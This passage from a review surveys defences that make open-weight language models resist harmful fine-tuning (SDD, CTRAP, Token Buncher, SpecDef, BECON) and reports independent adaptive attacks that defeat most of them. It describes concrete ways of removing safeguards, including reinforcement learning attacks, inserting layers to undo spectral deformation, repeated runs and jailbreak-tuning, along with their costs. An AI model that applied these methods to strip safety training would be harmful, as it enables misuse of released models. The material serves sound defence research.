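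General capability fell as intended after harmful fine-tuning, with the chat model's MMLU score dropping from 47.0% to 29.3%. Its score on OpenBookQA, a four-choice science test, dropped from 33.0% to 13.8%, which is worse than guessing. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations raised both scores slightly. The comparison leaves out the undefended model's scores after the same harmful fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much of the fall SDD caused. Fine-tuning can do such damage by itself, as it did in Guo and colleagues' experiments with harmless data.

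A safety-trained model that answers a harmful question with a biography will also puzzle honest users. Chen and colleagues therefore tested a variant that begins with a fixed refusal, and it resisted attacks about as well as the original. They concede that a refusal followed by irrelevant text still isn't how a person would decline.

### One simulated step towards collapse

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, chose an extreme form of damage. Their method trains the model so that, after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning, it answers everything with the word "error". The developer minimises

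L_align(θ) + λ · L_collapse(θ − α·g_h(θ)),

where L_align is the usual alignment loss and α is the size of the simulated step. L_collapse is the average of −log p("error") over each position in a set of ordinary dialogues, so it is low when the model predicts the same word whatever came before. The released weights never have to collapse. They only have to lie one harmful step away from weights that do.

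Yi and colleagues argue that selectively removing harmful knowledge cannot work, because a model that keeps its general abilities, unlike a collapsed model, can use them to relearn the harmful task. In their tests, a Llama-2 model with RepNoise caught up with the undefended model within about 400 steps of harmful training.

The CTRAP experiments simulated a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, where the attacker supplies only the data. All the attacks used LoRA at a single learning rate. Fine-tuning the undefended Gemma-2-9B on 100 harmful examples made 7.1% of its answers harmful, and 500 examples made 65.5% harmful. With CTRAP, 2.7% and 11.3% of answers were harmful, and almost all of that rise came after 300 examples. Averaged over the five sizes of attack, CTRAP reduced the share of harmful answers from 34.2% to 10.4% for Llama-2-7B and from 22.4% to 1.5% for Qwen2-7B. After fine-tuning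 on three harmless tasks, the accuracy of models with CTRAP was on average within a percentage point of the undefended models'.

There is less evidence of the collapse itself, because the main experiments measured harmfulness after harmful fine-tuning but not general capability. One sample answer shows the intended effect, with the model writing three words and then repeating "error" to the end. Yi and colleagues also describe the collapse loss as rising during an attack, but by their formula a rising loss would mean that the model was moving away from collapse.

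CTRAP is also sensitive to α, the size of the simulated step. In a test with 100 harmful examples, α = 0.1 kept harmfulness at 2.2%, but halving it gave 8.4% and multiplying it by five gave 10.8%. The researchers suggest that a badly sized step fails to imitate a real attack, and a developer can't know in advance what size an attacker will use. The longer attacks by Zloczower and colleagues raised harmfulness in every run. The models they attacked included SDD and CTRAP models but not SEAM ones.

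### Attackers who use reinforcement learning

All three methods assume an attacker who trains the model on harmful questions paired with harmful answers. An attacker who uses reinforcement learning needs only the questions and a way to score answers. The model writes several answers to each question, a second model rates how harmful they are, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely.

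Reinforcement learning is a better attack than ordinary harmful fine-tuning. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using about the same computing power. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary harmful fine-tuning at a common learning rate cut accuracy on school mathematics from 89.4% to 33.2%, while reinforcement learning left it at 89.2%. The model gave harmful answers to 45.0% of the HarmBench requests after reinforcement learning, compared with 38.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning took 50 minutes on two high-end graphics processors.

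Defences that trap the ordinary attack did little against reinforcement learning. After that attack, the 7B model gave harmful answers to 79% of StrongREJECT's questions with no defence, 72% with SEAM and 69% with CTRAP. SEAM plausibly failed because it was designed to oppose the gradient from a fixed set of harmful answers, and reinforcement learning follows a different gradient, computed from the model's own answers. Feng and colleagues' SEAM model had also lost much of its mathematical ability before any attack, a loss Wang and colleagues had not seen in theirs.

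Token Buncher takes away the variety that reinforcement learning needs. In the version they mainly tested, the model writes four answers to a question, and each answer's influence depends on how far its rating is above or below the average of the four. If all four are the same refusal, they get the same rating and there is nothing to reinforce. Feng and colleagues prove a general form of this,

|∇J| ≤ C · √H̄,

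where J is the average reward the attacker is trying to raise, H̄ is the model's average entropy per token on the harmful questions, and C is a constant. As entropy approaches zero, so does the attacker's gradient. The method is the reverse of TAR's, which trains the model to have maximum entropy after an attack.

Lowering entropy directly on a set of harmful questions did not generalise well. The 7B model still answered 42% of StrongREJECT's questions harmfully after the attack, because it gave varied answers to some questions outside its training set. Feng and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning for the defence as well. The reward is higher when the model gives lower-entropy answers to harmful questions and stays close to its original behaviour on ordinary ones. The model explores many possible answers during this training, which covers more of the cases an attacker might exploit.

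The coupling comes from a second component, the Token Noiser. A model that almost always begins with a refusal still ranks the other possible tokens sensibly, so once an attacker weakens the refusal, the harmful continuation is the next most likely. The Token Noiser scrambles that ranking. For each token of the answer to a harmful question, it trains the model to give the chosen token probability 1 − λ and to spread the remaining λ, set at 1%, over the rest of the vocabulary in random proportions. An attack that moves probability away from the refusal should then make random tokens more likely and produce gibberish.

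Feng and colleagues attacked three models of three to eight billion parameters with four reinforcement learning algorithms. The protected models gave harmful answers to at most 2% of the requests in either test, compared with 43% to 86% for the undefended models. On a version of the WMDP questions reworded to state a malicious purpose, the protected models scored 3% to 11% after the attacks, below the 15% to 17% that undefended models scored before any attack. Refusals count as wrong answers on these questions, so the low scores could reflect lost ability, refusal, or both. The low rates of harmful answers indicate that Token Buncher mostly blocks the attack, and the Token Noiser is a fallback if that fails.

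Knowing how the defence works helped attackers only a little. Raising the randomness of the sampled answers, sampling up to 16 per question, training for 500 steps and rewarding high entropy all left harmfulness on the 7B model at about 3% or less. Harmful questions very different from the defence's training data raised it to about 14%. Token Buncher targets only reinforcement learning, so an attacker could begin with ordinary harmful fine-tuning. To counter this, Feng and colleagues combine it with a defence such as SEAM, and report that the two-stage attack then damages the model's general performance.

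## Slowing fine-tuning down, and a proof of its limits

Several of the defences described so far delayed harmful fine-tuning but did not prevent it, and their developers could say only how long the delay had lasted in their own tests. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) take delay as the goal. They ask how many training steps a developer can force on someone who fine-tunes a released model, and how easily that person can get around the slowdown. Domenic Rosati also led the work on RepNoise.

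### Why high curvature forces small steps

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current weights, and curvature measures how quickly that slope changes as the weights move. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½ax², where x is the distance from the lowest point and a is the curvature. The gradient is ax, so a step with learning rate η turns x into

(1 − ηa) · x.

If η is greater than 2/a, every step overshoots and lands further from the bottom than the last.

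Suppose the loss has two directions, one with curvature 10 and one with curvature 1. The learning rate has to stay below 0.2. At 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance in the gentler direction, so halving that distance takes seven steps. If the sharper direction has curvature 10,000 instead, the learning rate has to stay below 0.0002. At 0.0001, each step removes only 0.01% of the remaining distance in the gentler direction, and halving it takes about 6,900 steps. Raising the curvature of the sharper direction therefore slows training along the gentler one, even though the gentler one hasn't changed.

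For a whole model, the smoothness constant L (a single number, unrelated to the losses written with an L earlier) limits how much the gradient can change. The gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points, and L is at least as large as the highest curvature. With the learning rate 1/L, gradient descent can bring the length of the gradient down to a small number ε within about

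(L · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖)² / ε² steps,

where θ₀ is the released weights and θ* is the point the attacker is heading for. Making L ten times larger multiplies this number by 100. Nesterov's accelerated method has the best possible guarantee for methods that use only gradients. On a bowl-shaped loss, it gets within ε of the lowest loss in about

√(2L · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) steps,

so a tenfold increase in L roughly triples the number.

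Both formulas give a number of steps that is always enough, but an actual run may finish sooner, so they can't prove by themselves that a particular model will train slowly. The stronger part of the argument is that training becomes unstable at a high learning rate, which experiments can test.

### Two routes set aside

Rosati and colleagues reject the idea of trapping the attacker in a bad local minimum, a point where the harmful loss is high but every small change to the weights makes it higher. They argue that theoretical work on large networks suggests such points are rare, that finding one takes an impractical amount of computation, and that training methods that add random noise can escape them.

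According to the formulas, increasing the distance ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ would also slow fine-tuning. But pretrained weights already lie close to good weights for most tasks, and earlier methods that tried to move them further from harmful ones didn't work. In the researchers' own tests, their defence worked about equally well whether or not the model's hazardous knowledge had first been suppressed, so the starting distance seems to matter little. These arguments from earlier research are reasonable, but they don't prove that both approaches must fail.

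### Spectral deformation

That leaves raising L, which a developer can do by changing the weights directly. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those amounts. Rosati and colleagues prove that the highest curvature is at least

σ_A · σ₁(W) · σ_C · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂,

where σ₁(W) is the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix W. The numbers σ_A and σ_C are singular values of the terms that multiply W in the second derivatives, and the cosines measure how well the main directions of these matrices line up. If they line up badly, a cosine can be zero and the bound is useless. In small self-attention networks, raising σ₁(W) from 1 to 1,000 increased the highest curvature from about 2.5 to 1,400 on average. The proof concerns the curvature of the network's output. This carries over to the loss when the model fits the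 attacker's examples badly, as it does early in an attack, but less reliably near the end.

The method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), splits a weight matrix into W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V only rotate. The developer multiplies the largest singular values by a number α, which gives Σ̃, and inserts a compensating layer C:

W̃ = UΣ̃Vᵀ and C = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ, so CW̃ = UΣVᵀ = W.

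A layer can be replaced by two layers that together do what the original did, apart from rounding errors. For example, a layer that multiplies its input by 2 might become one that multiplies by 20,000 followed by one that multiplies by 0.0001. If training then raises the second number by only 0.0001, the output doubles. With a learning rate low enough to avoid this, training barely changes the other weights.

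SpecDef needs no training. Deforming ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 20 billion weights, takes less than 15 seconds. Deforming every layer can double a model's size. The researchers suggest starting with α at about one divided by the lowest learning rate at which the model still learns. That rate is about one in a million for many language models, so α would start at about a million. With α at a billion, scores on MMLU and three other capability tests changed by a point or less.

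### Results without an adversary

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned deformed models at several learning rates, without trying to undo the deformation. An attack succeeded if the model scored above 60% on the harmful task. If the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) doubled first, they counted the defence as successful, because the attacker would be left with a broken model.

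| Attack | Steps to succeed without SpecDef | Smallest α tested at which every run collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning hazardous biology, eight-billion-weight Llama model | 26 to 120 | 2,500 |
| Harmful fine-tuning on BeaverTails, eight-billion-weight Llama model | 40 to 293 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA, gpt-oss-20b | 193 to 580 | 10,000 |

The multiplier needed varied by a factor of 400, so a developer has to find it by testing. A multiplier that is too small can even speed up training, because the gradients grow while the steps are still stable. The researchers also tried to restore Van Gogh's style to an image generator after it had been erased. With α at 10,000, SpecDef prevented this at a learning rate of 0.0001, but at 0.000001 the style came back about as fully as in the unprotected model. With α at a million, SpecDef prevented it at every rate they tried.

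SpecDef can resist even optimisers that estimate curvature and adjust their steps to it. The researchers tried three of these on a language model, and the most successful, Muon, still broke the model in every run with α at 100,000. They explain this with the theory of Newton's method, which uses second derivatives directly and whose speed depends on how quickly the curvature changes. SpecDef often increases that rate as well.

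SpecDef stops harmless fine-tuning too, so it doesn't meet the requirement that a useful defence should block only harmful fine-tuning.

### The limiting theorem

Rosati and colleagues first show that only changes to the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit while leaving the outputs unchanged. They assume a network that alternates weight matrices with fixed activation functions, which transform each number separately. They also assume that the inputs have limited size and that the activation functions and their first two derivatives do not amplify much. The data and the activation functions therefore contribute at most a constant factor to the curvature.

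The second theorem gives the cost of undoing such changes. Let n be the number of weight matrices and M the largest singular value in any of them. For any whole number k, an attacker can rewrite the network so that it gives the same outputs and its largest singular value is at most

M^(1/k),

by adding at most (k − 1) · n linear layers. The network then has about k times as many layers, so the cost grows in proportion to k. A developer gains little from a larger M. At k = 6, a singular value of a million falls to 10, and at k = 9 so does a value of a billion. Making the deformation a thousand times stronger therefore adds only three to k.

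The researchers tested this on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small model whose refusals normally disappear within ten steps of harmful fine-tuning. Deforming all its layers increased it from 360 million weights to 876 million. Undoing the defence then required about four times as many weights as that when α was 100,000, and about six times as many when α was a million. For α of ten million they report a tenfold increase, but their total of 4.99 billion weights is less than six times 876 million. Fine-tuning that model used 9.3 gigabytes of memory and took 7.5 seconds per step, up from 1.6 gigabytes and 2.7 seconds.

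These costs are small for a determined attacker. If an ordinary fine-tuning run costs tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues estimate, a tenfold increase brings it to hundreds. The theorem also shows what resources are enough to undo the defence, but an attacker might need fewer. The researchers think this unlikely, since simple shortcuts such as storing the weights at lower precision destroyed the model. They concede that SpecDef isn't secure, as they didn't try to hide its changes to the model.

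### Which defences the theorem covers

The theorem covers methods that slow training by raising curvature without changing the model's outputs. Rosati and colleagues argue that it extends to modern language models, because components such as attention and normalisation either have a limited effect on curvature or affect it through the weight matrices. They exclude attackers who can train a model from scratch or distil the released one.

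In the main text, the researchers go further and say that the attack works against any method that maximises training time on unsafe data. The theorem doesn't establish this claim, which depends on their arguments against bad local minima and greater distance. Their appendix is more careful. It reports nearly the same singular values in the original Llama model and in models protected by RepNoise, TAR, RMU and several other methods. These defences therefore don't work by raising curvature through the weights, and the researchers state that their framework doesn't rule them out as a class.

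Some of these defences seem instead to leave the model in a flat region of the loss, where the gradient on harmful data is too small for training to make progress. The researchers found in experiments that this flatness is also easy to undo, but they didn't prove it. The theorem doesn't cover filtered training data either, since an attacker who can train quickly still has to find the missing text.

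### Immunization through the condition number

Research on model immunization tries to make fine-tuning slow for harmful tasks and leave it easy for others. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, measure the difficulty of a task by its condition number,

κ = σ_max / σ_min,

the ratio of the highest curvature to the lowest. In the earlier two-direction example, κ was 10 at first and then 10,000. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate satisfies

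‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t · ‖w₀ − w*‖²,

where w_t is the weights after t steps and w* is the best weights. The larger κ is, the more slowly the right-hand side shrinks.

Zheng and colleagues consider an attacker who leaves the pretrained model fixed and trains only a new output layer on its activations. They call a model immunized if its activations give the harmful task a much higher κ than the raw data would, its activations don't raise κ for the developer's own task, and it still performs well on that task.

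The analysis treats the model as a single matrix θ, so the matrix of second derivatives is θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX summarises how the data X vary. Both tasks share θ, so if K is the same for both, their condition numbers are always equal and immunization is impossible.

Zheng and colleagues also point out that if the main directions of the two datasets line up perfectly, no θ can push one condition number to its maximum and the other to its minimum. A model can still meet their definition in such a case. Suppose K is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1 for the developer's task and 2 and 1 for the harmful task. Shrinking the first input to a tenth changes the condition number from 100 to 1 for the developer's task and from 2 to 50 for the harmful one. The definition is harder to meet when the two datasets vary in nearly the same way, as harmful and harmless text probably do. The researchers report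 that their method also worked on deep image classifiers, where the theory doesn't strictly apply.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap in this reasoning. The inequality gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance, which may fall much faster. In the two-direction example, an attacker who starts off-centre only in the sharp direction reaches the bottom in one step with the learning rate 1/σ_max, however large κ is. The paper derives a lower limit on the remaining loss that stays high if κ is large and the gradients along the attacker's path are small. A developer therefore has to create a plateau as well as a high condition number.

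Their method, BECON, does both. It simulates one step of fixed length ρ along the harmful gradient and penalises the resulting fall in the harmful loss, which is roughly ρ times the gradient's length. To raise κ in a large language model, it estimates curvature from the gradients on small groups of harmful examples, then enlarges the largest of these gradients and shrinks the smallest. Nguyen and colleagues report that BECON resisted harmful fine-tuning and mostly preserved the model's general performance and its ability to be trained on harmless tasks.

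Plateaus don't need large singular values, so the limiting theorem doesn't apply to that part of BECON. But they resemble the flat regions that Rosati and colleagues found easy to undo in earlier defences. BECON's proof also assumes plain gradient descent on a loss that curves upwards everywhere, which doesn't describe how language models are fine-tuned. So only attacks on BECON can show how long its protection lasts.

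### Safety without attackers and security against them

Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, in which nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from a security regime with motivated attackers. In the safety regime, slower training could prevent users from removing refusal by accident, or limit the unsafe habits a model might pick up when training rewards them. The limiting theorem matters little in this regime. But SpecDef isn't ready for this use because it would also prevent the training the user wanted. The researchers suggest that later versions could restrict only certain kinds of data, and cite Zheng's work as a starting point.

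In the security regime, they expect the extra computation needed for training to deter people with little skill or computing power but not, for example, a state that wants to develop weapons. Casual misuse falls between the two regimes. Someone who runs a standard fine-tuning script would probably fail against SpecDef but could download a copy that someone more skilled had already restored.

The researchers leave several routes open. Developers could combine defences to make them harder to undo, or change the models' architecture. They could also use hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running, or functional encryption, which lets someone compute one permitted result from encrypted data without seeing the rest. The researchers tested only combined defences, and only against ordinary fine-tuning, without trying to undo the deformation. When they added SpecDef to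 a model protected by TAR, every run collapsed at a smaller α than SpecDef needed alone. With RepNoise, though, a small α made the model easier to attack. Hardware attestation and functional encryption would restrict who can read or alter the weights, so a model protected this way would no longer be fully open-weight.

### Whether the theorem reaches coupling

The limiting theorem is about how fast training proceeds, whereas coupling affects what kind of model it produces. If every harmful model the attacker can reach has lost its general capability, faster training only produces a damaged model sooner. SpecDef also damages models during an attack, but any kind of training can cause that damage, and the attacker can avoid it by restoring normal curvature.

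Whether the theorem applies to a self-degrading model depends on why the model collapses. SEAM's capability fell furthest at the two highest learning rates, as it would if high curvature were the cause. If SEAM's training raises curvature through the weights, an attacker could undo that part of the defence with the resources the theorem specifies. But a SEAM model also collapsed after 50,000 steps at a very low learning rate, where instability is a less likely cause. That collapse fits better with a real conflict between the harmful and ordinary tasks. Rosati and colleagues didn't test SEAM or CTRAP, partly because the developers had not released protected models. Measuring the curvature of such models before and after the defence is applied would help to separate the two explanations.

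## How well the defences have held under adaptive attack

Researchers who build a defence are usually the first to attack it, and they tend to use the kinds of attack it was designed to resist. Since late 2024, other groups have repeated and extended those tests, and most of the defences have done much worse.

### What a fair test requires

Computer scientists learned to insist on testing defences against adaptive attacks from work on image classifiers, where tiny changes to a picture can fool the model. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that, after a decade of that research, defences published at leading conferences still regularly fail when someone slightly adapts the attack.

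Developers can limit the resistance they claim for a model, for example to fine-tuning with a certain amount of computation. Testers then have to search thoroughly for attacks within that limit. Qi and colleagues compare defences to household safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover explosives or longer attempts.

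A thorough search needs an attacker who knows how the defence works and changes approach when something fails. The attacker should try many settings and repeat runs, because a real attacker can try again and keep the best result. The training budget should grow until further training stops helping. Testers should also do the two checks described earlier, which are to run the same attack on an undefended copy of the model and to measure capability as well as harmfulness. Four research groups have each met some of these conditions.

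### Repeating the original attacks

Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise and TAR on the models that the developers had released. They mostly used attacks that the developers claimed the defences could resist, and they checked their own versions of the methods with the developers.

The original tests of RepNoise always used the attacker's training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2 model subjected to the same attack. The published scores fell within the range of the five runs, so the original measurements were sound, but an attacker could beat the defence by repeating the attack a few times. The attack succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers'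 training program with a widely used one.

TAR had the same weakness. Its developers had reported that two attacks failed to restore hazardous biology knowledge and that a third raised accuracy on the WMDP questions to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each passed 60%, close to the undefended model's score. They found that the gradients were extremely large in the first few training steps, which can wreck a model before it learns anything. A small change to the training schedule made the attack succeed reliably. They suspect that TAR's protection relies on this early instability, so an attacker who keeps training stable can get around it.

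RepNoise and TAR were both supposed to remove harmful knowledge or put it out of reach. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its ability to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on the ordinary text its developers had used to preserve capability largely restored its accuracy on hazardous biology. Some of that recovery could have come from the text itself, since Qi and colleagues note that an early version contained many biology-related passages. The RepNoise result has no such explanation and agrees with the earlier evidence from probes that the method leaves information about harm in place.

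Test results can depend as much on how testers ask the questions as on how they train the model. When testers compared the probabilities that the first TAR model gave to the four answer letters, it scored about 25% on hazardous biology, the same as guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its full answers, it scored above 45%. The corrected model no longer had this weakness, but it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" A multiple-choice test alone would have missed most of this damage, since the model scored 55.0% on MMLU, compared with 65.7% for the undefended model, but 4.8% on school mathematics, compared with 74.4%.

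### How quickly hazardous knowledge returns

Rosati and colleagues attacked models protected by ten earlier defences, including RepNoise, and counted the training steps each model needed to relearn hazardous biology, measured as scoring above 60% on the WMDP biology questions. They tried five learning rates and repeated each attack with three random seeds. The longest runs lasted 510 steps.

| Model | Score before the attack | Steps to 60% at the lowest learning rate | Steps to 60% at the other four rates |
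|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 48% | 93 | 10 to 30 |
| RMU | 26% | Not reached | 23 to 40 |
| Circuit breaking | 25% | 300 | 23 to 33 |
| RepNoise | 33% | Not reached | 30 to 40 |
| TAR | 29% | Not reached | 66 to 126 |

At the lowest learning rate, the TAR model scored only 31% after 510 steps, whereas the undefended model had passed 60% after 93. At every other rate, the TAR model also passed 60%, but took three to seven times as many steps as the undefended one. Most of these defences would have looked strong to a tester who used only the lowest rate. The attacks didn't double any of these models' perplexity on ordinary text, so the attacker recovered the knowledge without the collapse that a coupled safeguard should cause.

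The step counts are only a rough measure of recovery because they include both relearning suppressed material and learning the test's subject for the first time. Even the undefended model began at 48% and had to learn something new to reach 60%.

This makes the result for filtered training data hard to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues' most heavily filtered model began at 41% and passed 60% after 126 steps at the highest learning rate, but did not reach 60% within 510 steps at the next highest. O'Brien and colleagues' own attacks had lasted 10,000 steps. However, their unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the same subject, so recovering what the filter removed would not explain a score of 60%. Rosati and colleagues may have trained the model on text closer to the test questions. The comparison also lacks an unfiltered version of the same model, which would show how much of the delay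 the filter caused.

### Harmful and still capable

Each of these tests covers a few attacks on one kind of model. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, tested 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion weights against nine attacks. Two attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one disturbed its internal activations without changing its weights. An automated search tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, for a total of 7,560 attempts.

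From each set of 40 attempts, the researchers kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT harmfulness score, provided the model had lost no more than a tenth of its original MMLU-Pro score.

This limit makes the experiment a direct test of coupling. If a safeguard is coupled, every harmful model falls below the limit, so the testers discard them all and the best remaining score is low. A high score means at least one attack produced a harmful model that kept nine-tenths of its measured capability, so the safeguard is separable at that budget.

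On all 21 models, the worst attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful examples written like the prompts people use to get around refusals. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA.

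Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released with defences built in. TAR did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Less than a third of that difference came from the model not answering in the requested format, so the defence itself had already removed much of the capability that an attacker was supposed to lose. The limit is relative to each model's own score before the attack, so an attacked TAR model could pass with about 16%.

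Measurement error could have caused a few attacks to be wrongly counted as successful. Hossain and colleagues measured capability with 560 MMLU-Pro questions, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points for a model scoring 45%. An attack on such a model still counted if the score fell by no more than 4.5 points. Taking the best of 40 attempts also favours runs in which the capability score was high by chance. These effects are too small to explain why all 21 models failed. Larger models did no better in a preliminary test, where harmful LoRA fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with eight billion weights.

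Some small models showed signs of a weak, accidental coupling. When the researchers raised the limit on lost ability from 10% to 20%, harmfulness rose noticeably for the Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights, so the most harmful versions of these models had lost somewhat more of their abilities.

### Rebuilding the defences

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models, using the settings in the original papers. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, but the average score after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

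SDD was the only self-degrading defence of the seven. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, its average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's, as were the averages for Booster and two other defences. Since the capability limit applied here too, attackers obtained harmful SDD models without the capability loss that the method is designed to cause.

These defences may need tuning for each model, so Hossain and colleagues searched for the best settings of Booster and of another version of TAR. They tuned both against a much weaker attack, with few training steps and only a small share of harmful examples. The tuned Booster cut harmfulness after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. After full-strength harmful fine-tuning, every version still had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. Hossain and colleagues did not tune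 SDD in this way, so its failure in their tests may be partly due to poor settings.

### Seventy-two longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack. They applied six defences to four models with seven or eight billion weights, then fine-tuned each defended model on the same 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They also fine-tuned the undefended models in the same way. Each run passed through the data three times, in 3,375 steps, and the researchers measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points. They had chosen the settings for four of the defences, including SDD, by testing, so poor tuning is a weaker objection here.

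In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Its StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, but the increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so counting any increase as a success for the attacker is a lenient test.

The defences failed most clearly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate. The six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528. Once the attacker had trained for long enough, the model was almost as harmful with any of the defences as with none.

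In some runs, continued training made the model more harmful without reducing its capabilities. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness score of a Llama-2 model defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its average score on four capability tests rose from 45% to 54%. In most defended models, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over roughly the same part of training as in the undefended model, so several of these defences delayed the attack little, if at all.

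The main exception was VAA on the Zephyr model, where harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But VAA had reduced Zephyr's capability score by more than a third before the attack, and the score was 37.8% after the attack at the highest learning rate. The researchers don't know whether the defence would have lasted through a longer attack.

In other runs, harmfulness rose but capability fell. With VAA on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while capability fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, about the score expected from guessing on four-choice questions. VAA is a blocking defence, but here it behaved more like a self-degrading one. With CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and capability fell from 57.4% to 50.1%, a relative loss of almost 13%, which is slightly over Hossain and colleagues' limit.

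An attacker might be able to avoid these losses. The attack trained only on harmful examples and did nothing to preserve general capability, and an attacker could also have stopped at any earlier checkpoint. The researchers used one dataset and one random seed, and tested none of the defences that try to remove information, such as RepNoise. The experiment tests longer training well, but it isn't a fully adaptive attack, so it probably understates what a skilled attacker could do.

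### What happened to the self-degrading models

The independent evidence on self-degrading models covers SDD and CTRAP. SDD failed Hossain and colleagues' test for coupling on two models. In Zloczower and colleagues' longest runs at the highest learning rate, both SDD and CTRAP ended almost as harmful as the undefended Llama-3.1 model. The CTRAP result on Zephyr is the best evidence that the trap sometimes works, but the attacked model still kept most of its score, and an attacker would have done better starting from the undefended Zephyr.

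SEAM has the strongest published results of the three, but neither group attacked it. The outside evidence on how it withstands fine-tuning comes mainly from the Token Buncher experiments, where it failed against reinforcement learning, but Feng and colleagues were testing it as a competitor to their own method. An independent test using harmful fine-tuning that also preserves capability, an attack the SEAM paper left for later work, would be much more informative.

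Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that the protection TAR and SEAM give against training also doesn't extend to changes that involve no training.

### Claims beside independent results

The developers' results and the independent ones often come from different tests, so the table compares broad outcomes. The harmfulness scores in the last column run from 0 to 1.

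| Defence | Developers' own result | Independent result |
|---|---|---|
| TAR, for hazardous biology | 35% accuracy on average after attacks of 500 steps | Above 60% in the best of five runs (Qi and colleagues); 60% within 66 to 126 steps at four of five learning rates (Rosati and colleagues) |
| RepNoise | Over 90% of harmful questions refused after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples | Best of five runs almost as harmful as the undefended model at two of three learning rates (Qi and colleagues) |
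| SDD | No answers with the worst harm score after training on 100 harmful examples | Average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model on two models (Hossain and colleagues) |
| CTRAP | Share of harmful answers cut from 34% to 10% on Llama-2 | Harmfulness up from 0.03 to 0.52 on Zephyr, with capability down from 57% to 50% (Zloczower and colleagues) |

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In their conclusion, Tamirisa and colleagues describe TAR as the first method to prove robust under the tests they considered. That may well be true, but such a claim means little when the developers choose the attacks.

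The number of steps is also a poor guide to how difficult an attack is, because each step costs so little. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' attack cost about $200 in computing, or two cents a step. At that rate, 126 steps would cost about $2.50, 500 steps $10, and the 3,375 steps of Zloczower and colleagues' runs less than $70. These figures are approximate, because the real cost depends on the size of the model and how much text each step uses. Thousands of steps can also be run in minutes, according to Casper and colleagues.

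Searching for a good attack costs more than running one once. Forty attempts at $10 each cost $400, which is still cheap, and once one person has found settings that work, others can reuse them. Lack of skill may be a bigger obstacle for many attackers, but the essay argues that it is shrinking too, because AI agents are getting better at the engineering work that tampering requires.

### The case for delay

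Several of the researchers who broke these defences still think that partial protection is useful. Qi and colleagues accept that the defences may make attacks harder in some cases, and that even a method that fails against determined attackers could stop people from removing safeguards by accident. Rosati and colleagues think slower training is useful for the same reason, when nobody is trying to defeat it. Tamirisa and colleagues go further and argue that their results show that progress on tamper resistance is possible.

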